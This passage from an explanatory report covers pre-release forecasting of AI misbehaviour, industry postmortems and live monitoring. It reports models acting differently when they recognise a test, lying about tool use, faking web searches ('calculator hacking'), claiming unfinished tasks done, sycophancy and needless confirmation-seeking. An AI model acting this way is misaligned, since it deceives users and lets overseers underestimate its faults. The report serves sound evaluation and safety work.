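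Experiments that measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour have found effects in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

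*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. It compares agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in live use, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, and performance shifted in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and live use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

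These results may be compatible, since the line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Together they suggest that a tester cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave better in tests. The bias depends on the model and on what it infers the test is measuring.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, addresses both problems by testing a new model on conversations that real users had with an older one. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for the population of Lagos, got an answer, and then asked how fast the city was growing. The test keeps everything up to the second question, discards GPT-5.2's reply to it and has GPT-5.4 write a new one. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

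1. Take recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details, and pick user messages from them at random. Keep each message and what came before it, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
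4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a method for detecting each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. If the company releases the model, apply the same methods to its live conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

X → Y means that candidate model X answers in conversations from the older model Y. For each kind of misbehaviour c, the measured rate r_c(X → Y) is an estimate of r_c(X), the rate once X is in service.

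Step 5 sets the method apart from most safety testing. A forecast of 20 harassing replies per 100,000 can turn out to be wrong, whereas a score on a set of difficult prompts isn't a specific prediction that later events could disprove. If the developer publishes both the forecast and the rate observed after release, outsiders can judge it by its record.

The replayed conversations also contain few signs of a test. When GPT-5.2 answered in its own old conversations, the copies used to detect tests classified 5.12% of the results as tests, close to the 5.38% for real use. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of cases and oversight in 0.076%, both slightly below the live rates. Because the same model had written the earlier replies, this comparison does not show whether a newer model would notice that those replies did not sound like its own.

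### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in versions that reason before answering. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and nine concerned conduct, such as the model claiming to have finished a task it had not done. A GPT-5 model judged all the replies, so every rate depends on that judge's accuracy. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

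The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, the live rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in either model and so predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

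OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate. Forecast and observed rates also rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs. The correlation is less informative than the typical error, because the rates run from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000 and a method can achieve a high correlation by ranking common misbehaviours above rare ones. The correlation would be the same if every forecast were ten times too low.

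A developer could also forecast without any simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Here are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
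| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been a valuable warning, because the rate tripled. But for harassment and fabricated facts, the old rate predicted the new one better than the simulation did. The simulation was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation suggested that this had nearly disappeared, but in live use it was 21 times more common than forecast.

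To compare the two methods overall, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K cases observed in N replies:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score is better, and the score rises sharply when a forecaster treats something as nearly impossible and it then happens often. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test for an overall advantage found no evidence of one (p = 0.66). A few categories dominate that average. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

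The simulation did better in categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, winning 8 of 11. Developers most need to know about these categories, but they can't identify them until after release and have only the forecasts before then. Compared with GPT-5.2's observed rates, the forecasts implied that the rates of five of the 20 misbehaviours would at least double or halve. Three of the five moved in the forecast direction, while calculator hacking and fabricated facts moved the other way.

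The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. In the final figures, the simulation still does better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), though Williams and colleagues say this result no longer counts as confirmation. The forecasts registered before the release did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

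The evidence that testing before release can find new kinds of fault comes from a single case. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it in a simulation of that release. The fault was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence about rarer ones.

### Why the largest errors arose

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulated conditions differ from the live ones. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 in its own live conversations. Any difference between that replay and the live rates must come from the conditions, since the model and the conversations are the same. Differences in conditions explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the live service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

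They suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the live service's software. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should avoid errors as large as the one for calculator hacking.

Testing is harder when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and its next step depends on what each call returns. Nobody can fully recreate the state those systems were in on the day of the original conversation. Connecting an untested model to the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as a leak of private data.

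The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulating model could look up the original conversation and a database of past tool responses. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and had read-only access to network services. A third model was then shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. Without these aids, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

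That is a strong result, but the team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds and used only tasks for which it had a complete record of the code. Convincing continuations could also contain too much or too little misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words. The original conversation also becomes less useful when the new model takes a different route through the task, which is when its behaviour is most likely to be new.

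Replaying one reply at a time similarly cannot reveal the trouble Keeta's first model had in service, where its own small errors led it into unfamiliar situations. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, though those experiments concerned ordinary chat.

### What the sample leaves out

The main study used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from OpenAI employees and ChatGPT Enterprise customers. It also excluded Codex and all traffic from other companies' software through OpenAI's API. A company like Nubank, which rents its models, could not assume that the forecasts apply to its customers.

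The check after release left out the same traffic. Close agreement between forecast and outcome therefore shows only that the method works for the conversations it covers. People may well choose a temporary chat because they have something sensitive to ask.

Past conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. Even without a new release, usage changes from week to week. For the typical misbehaviour, the rate in production varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long stretch of past traffic and now think the most recent weeks might have worked better.

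### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which was collected in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. They had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each conversation, then compared how often misalignments appeared in those replies with how often they appeared in the models' live use.

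The old conversations gave better forecasts than one might expect. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could be much further off. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate.

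Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which sometimes holds the only evidence that the model had identified its statement as false. Hiding the reasoning from the judging model raised the average error for misconduct only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

The public version fails for agents. Six of the categories, such as claiming to have completed a task or promising to continue in the background, relate mainly to tool use, and errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The cause is probably the data, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

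Companies cannot share their users' conversations with one another, but public data allow comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that probes models with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that both methods mostly measure everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

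An outsider can run all of this without OpenAI's permission, but only the developer can supply the live rates needed to check whether the forecasts were right.

### Failures too rare to sample

Realistic conversations make the trials more representative, but the rule of three still applies. If a fault never appears in 700,000 conversations, the rule bounds its rate at about 1 in 233,000, assuming someone would recognise the fault from one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would need ten examples to be sure of noticing a new kind of misbehaviour. With that assumption and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, the threshold rises to about 1 in 35,000. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's live conversations, which is evidence only about faults more common than that.

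According to OpenAI, testing before release can reveal known misbehaviours down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a slightly rarer misbehaviour would still occur nearly 500 times daily.

Williams and colleagues suggest looking harder where failures are likely and then correcting for having done so. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns medicine doses, and the model gives dangerous advice in 1% of those. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, so a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one case. A tester who samples 10,000 conversations about doses would expect to find 100, enough for a fairly precise estimate of the 1%. Multiplying by the topic's share of traffic then gives the overall rate:

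overall rate = (share of topic 1 × failure rate in topic 1) + (share of topic 2 × failure rate in topic 2) + …

The tester has to know where to look. For conversations that are not about doses, the only evidence is still the random sample, with the same bound of 3/n. The correction also fails for dangers from a new model's new abilities, because there may be no past conversations that used those abilities.

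Red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model, can find such failures without waiting for them to turn up in a sample. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but does not show how often users will meet it. OpenAI uses both approaches. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, adversarial audits and monitoring of models during training and internal use.

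## What failures got past testing, and how were they found?

Companies run many of these tests before releasing an update, yet faulty updates still reach users. Some of the best evidence of how this happens comes from postmortems, in which a company explains what went wrong and what it will change. Three detailed postmortems cover OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026.

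### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in ChatGPT. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company builds such updates. Engineers try many small changes to training separately, then combine them in one model. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

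This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of the user and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply three points higher than a flattering one, and two changes to training each favour the flattering reply by two points. The frank reply still wins by a point with either change alone, so a test of that change finds little wrong, but when both are made the flattering reply wins by a point and training pushes the model towards flattery. Sculley and colleagues described this kind of entanglement. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time,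 so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The update passed its offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

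Another weakness of the A/B test was that one of its measures, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, was the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on that measure even if its answers have become worse in other ways.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it released the update.

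The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's written instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B test results look good. That promise may be hard to keep, because managers would have to hold back a popular update because of a few testers' unease.

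### Three faults in the systems that run Claude

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the models, not in the models themselves.

The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Anthropic was preparing these servers to let Sonnet 4 handle up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once. From 5 August, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers balanced traffic between servers unintentionally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

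The problem affected users unevenly because routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One person could get poor answers throughout a conversation while another noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted on Amazon's cloud service never exceeded 0.18%.

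The other two faults affected how the serving software picks each token from the model's probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, and they then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault began with an earlier repair. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

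But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there anyway as a precaution.

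Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. The evaluations missed the deterioration partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, such as a bad token, and still completes the task. An evaluation that bypasses the live routing cannot detect a routing fault. Even with live routing, an evaluation's score would have fallen by only about 0.8 percentage points in early August, assuming that every misrouted request failed.

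Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. The rules limit engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but it kept engineers from reading many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

At first, the complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. As they became more frequent and persistent, Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints together looked like random deterioration.

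Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, credits "detailed community reports" with helping to isolate the faults. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had resolved two of them. Three days later, it added that the token-selection fault had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, which was slightly less efficient, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of the serving software from broken ones. It said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service and build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

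### A setting, a cache and a line of instructions in Claude Code

Claude Code consists of a Claude model and the software that gives the model instructions, tools and a record of its work. In the spring of 2026, three changes to that software made Claude Code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7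 April.

The caching fault was a programming mistake. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at each turn, so that the model has a record of why it made particular edits. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the program kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model worked with less and less information about why it had started. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the fault also used up their usage allowances faster, because the system could no longer reuse text it had already processed.

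The faulty code passed multiple human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and hid the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions built for the public. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

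The last change added one line to the model's written instructions. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, it told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and to keep final replies under about 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no deterioration. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed that this line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

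InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an outside analysis that supports the complaints. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude Code had become more likely to edit code without researching it first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but these symptoms fit the faults it describes.

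InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief still in place after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not in the line Anthropic withdrew, so both accounts may be correct.

Anthropic said more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public. It plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. Changes that might make the model less capable will reach users gradually, after a waiting period that gives problems time to appear.

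### Comparing the failures

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattering update | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September 2025 | 30 to more than 42 days |
| Claude: out-of-place tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude: faulty search for the most probable tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September 2025 (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 days |
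| Claude Code: lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code: repeated loss of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code: limits on reply length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

The date for the routing fix is the day Anthropic began deploying it. The company finished the rollout on its own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September, and was still working on the rollout to Amazon's when it published the postmortem.

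Only the GPT-4o update changed learned behaviour. OpenAI could not delete the flattery from the model's parameters, so it withdrew the whole update, including any improvements. Anthropic's failures came from the surrounding software and settings, but users experienced them as a less capable model. Once Anthropic had found the cause of each failure, it could fix it without retraining.

Finding the cause took longer when a fault affected only some of the traffic. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within three days of starting the rollout, after the update had reached everyone. The routing fault affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks, until an unrelated change made it much more common. The lower default effort also stayed in place for almost five weeks, even though Anthropic had announced it in the program and knew what it had changed.

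Users' reports mattered each time. At OpenAI, staff watched them over the weekend along with other signals. For Claude Code, Anthropic says that users' feedback and the reproducible examples they posted made it possible to identify and fix the problems. The broader evaluation then showed which line of the instructions was causing a problem. Reports also depend on someone watching the work. One user quoted by InfoQ warned that in automated workflows, drops in quality are "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

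At least one of these faults could have been found without user reports. When investigating the caching fault, Anthropic had Opus 4.7 review the code changes that had introduced it. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The bug involved the interaction between Claude Code, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer who saw only one of them could easily miss it. Anthropic is now giving its automated reviewer access to more repositories.

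This was an easier task than ordinary review, because the engineers already knew which changes were faulty. Anthropic does not say how often Opus 4.7 wrongly flags harmless code, and it released the model three weeks after the bug. Still, the result suggests that better review might have stopped the bug before release.

Anyone could understand the line limiting reply length, but only measurement could reveal its effect on coding, so better code review would not have caught the problem. The evaluation that revealed it could have been run before release, as could a test for sycophancy in GPT-4o. The routing fault was harder to anticipate because its worst effects came from an interaction with a later change to live traffic.

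### Other investigations

Complaints do not always lead to a single serious fault. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that claims that models have deteriorated are often unfounded, which made the Claude faults of August 2025 notable. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, later spent a week looking for the cause of growing complaints and found no large fault that explained them.

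The Codex team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and results got worse when the program repeatedly summarised long conversations to save space. A bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team also ruled out some possible causes, including two extra newline characters in requests and two months of prompt changes. For the investigation, all OpenAI employees moved to the same setup as outside customers, months before Anthropic promised a similar change.

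Since April 2026, at least one more detailed postmortem has dealt with learned behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar led to a check, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

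The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found most of it among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's reward signal had favoured replies with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined. Training then spread the habit to replies without the Nerdy instructions, probably in part because the model's own outputs were used as training examples.

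A rollback could not easily remove a habit that had entered the training data. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did, despite never having the Nerdy option. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. This habit was mostly harmless, but a more damaging one could spread between models in the same way.

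Other companies' faults since then have looked more like Anthropic's. On 12 September 2026, Tibo reported several causes of complaints about GPT-6 Astra in Codex, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). Stored instructions written for earlier models were activating too often or preventing the model from checking its work. An optional experiment with how Codex managed the conversation, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could make the model stop early or answer an old message. Some misconfigured servers had also measurably reduced quality. The report doesn't include starting dates or identify the checks the faults had passed. Users of the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-5 models also reported garbled and repetitive output, which occurred under heavy load, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's published account.

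Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases, because companies choose which failures to explain in public and do not say how many other updates they made. Anthropic says it does not usually share as much technical detail as it did about the faults of August 2025. The published cases may also make users seem better at finding faults than they are. People notice a Thai word in an English answer, but they may never complain about a wrong answer that looks right, and without complaints the company may never investigate.

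## How is a system checked once people are using it?

Users' complaints exposed most of the faults in Claude and Claude Code, but a company can also look for faults itself by measuring the live service. Monitoring ordinary software mostly means timing responses, counting errors and checking that the servers are running. A learned system needs those measurements too, but it can do well on all of them while giving wrong answers.

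### What a team can watch

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that can issue refunds. Naveed and colleagues divide a learned system into five layers, and the shop could watch each of them:

- the input data, to see whether order records are complete, recent and in the expected format;
- the model's output, to see whether replies are correct and follow the shop's policy;
- the agent's sequence of actions, to see which tools it called, in what order and with what results;
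- the serving infrastructure, to see whether the computers and networks are fast and available;
- outcomes for people, to see whether customers got the refunds they were owed.

The sequence of actions matters because the agent can take bad steps and still produce a correct final message. It might pay the right refund after opening another customer's records, or after calling the same tool twenty times.

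Operators cannot tell wrong decisions from right ones by measuring the servers, because both take about the same time to compute and have the same format. When the grocery delivery business stopped receiving weather data, its code filled the gaps with default values. Its demand model could still have responded to every request promptly and without server errors.

Watching the input data would have exposed that problem, but a change in the data does not always make the answers worse. A tax-software company might gain many younger customers without its audit-risk model becoming less accurate. A model can also become less accurate while its inputs stay the same. If the tax authority starts auditing landlords more often, customers' returns look the same, but the model's predictions are now wrong. Engineers call this change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes concept drift. Only two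 of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed describe monitoring it, although many describe monitoring changes in the inputs.

Rao and colleagues classify monitoring by its purpose. Their March 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It has six categories, shown here with an invented example of each for a bank's chatbot:

| Category | Question | Example |
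|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of card requests it handles correctly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Share of customers who have to repeat a question |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts to obtain another customer's data |
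| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Share of loan conversations that include a required warning |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effect on customers' debts over several years |

Human factors made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Participants also complained that they had no agreed standards for what to measure or how, so two companies could both say they monitor functionality and mean different things.

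### Outcomes, experts, test questions and ratings

The best evidence that an answer was right is what happened afterwards, but this ground truth may arrive late or never. A tax authority might audit a return two years after a customer files it using tax software, by which time the software company may have replaced the model several times. Acting on a prediction can also distort the record. If the software warns a customer of a high audit risk, the customer may correct the return and avoid the audit, which makes a useful warning look like a false alarm in the record.

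A team that cannot wait for outcomes can ask experts to judge a random sample of replies. Unlike a set of invented questions, a random sample has the same mix of conversations as the live service. It reveals common faults quickly, but a sample small enough for people to read will miss most rare ones. Expert review is also slow and expensive. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mainly by Google employees, describes the speed of human review as a bottleneck.

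The team can also send the live service a fixed set of questions with known answers, perhaps every hour. Because the questions stay the same, a fall in the score cannot come from a change in what customers ask. Anthropic promised continuous checks of its live service after the faults of August 2025. Even with such checks, the routing fault would have been hard to detect while it affected less than 1% of requests. A fixed set also covers only the problems its writers thought of, and it becomes less useful if the questions end up in a later model's training data.

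User ratings are easy to collect and come from real use, but few people give them. One participant in the NIST workshops said that customers tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues note that people may not report a problem because reporting is too much trouble or because they do not know they can. People who are affected by a system but do not use it, such as a courier whom a chatbot wrongly blames for a missing order, have no way to rate it. Ratings can also be misleadingly good, as they were for the flattering version of GPT-4o.

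Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues conclude that complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough by themselves for health applications. They expect people's questions to change as they get used to a model, so a developer has to keep looking for new failures even if the model has not changed.

### Model graders

A language model can grade every reply soon after the service sends it, which no team of experts could do. But when faults are rare, most of the replies it flags are false alarms, even if it grades accurately.

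Suppose 0.1% of a service's replies are faulty. A grader catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable replies. For a million replies, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8% of the flags mark real faults. The grader judged about 99% of the replies correctly, but there are so many acceptable replies that the 1% it wrongly flagged far outnumber the faults. At two minutes per flag, one person would need about nine working weeks to read them all. A company that reported the share of flagged replies as its fault rate would be reporting eleven times the true rate.

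If the team knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the figure. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a relation that, in terms of faults, is:

flag rate = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true fault rate

Rearranging it gives the true rate:

true fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the corrected rate is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes the correction from a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

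To measure the grader's error rates, people have to label a sample of replies as faulty or acceptable and compare their labels with the grader's. The flags alone are not enough, because a service with no faults would still have a flag rate of 1.089% if the grader wrongly flagged 1.089% of its replies. The catch rate is the share of faulty replies in the sample that the grader flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flagged.

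Measuring the rate of a rare fault takes a very large sample of labelled acceptable replies. With 1,000 of them, the estimated false-alarm rate would usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. An estimate of 0.9% would give a corrected fault rate of 0.21%, twice the true figure, and an estimate of 1.1% would give a negative rate. Measuring the fault rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 240,000 labelled acceptable replies, according to Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty.

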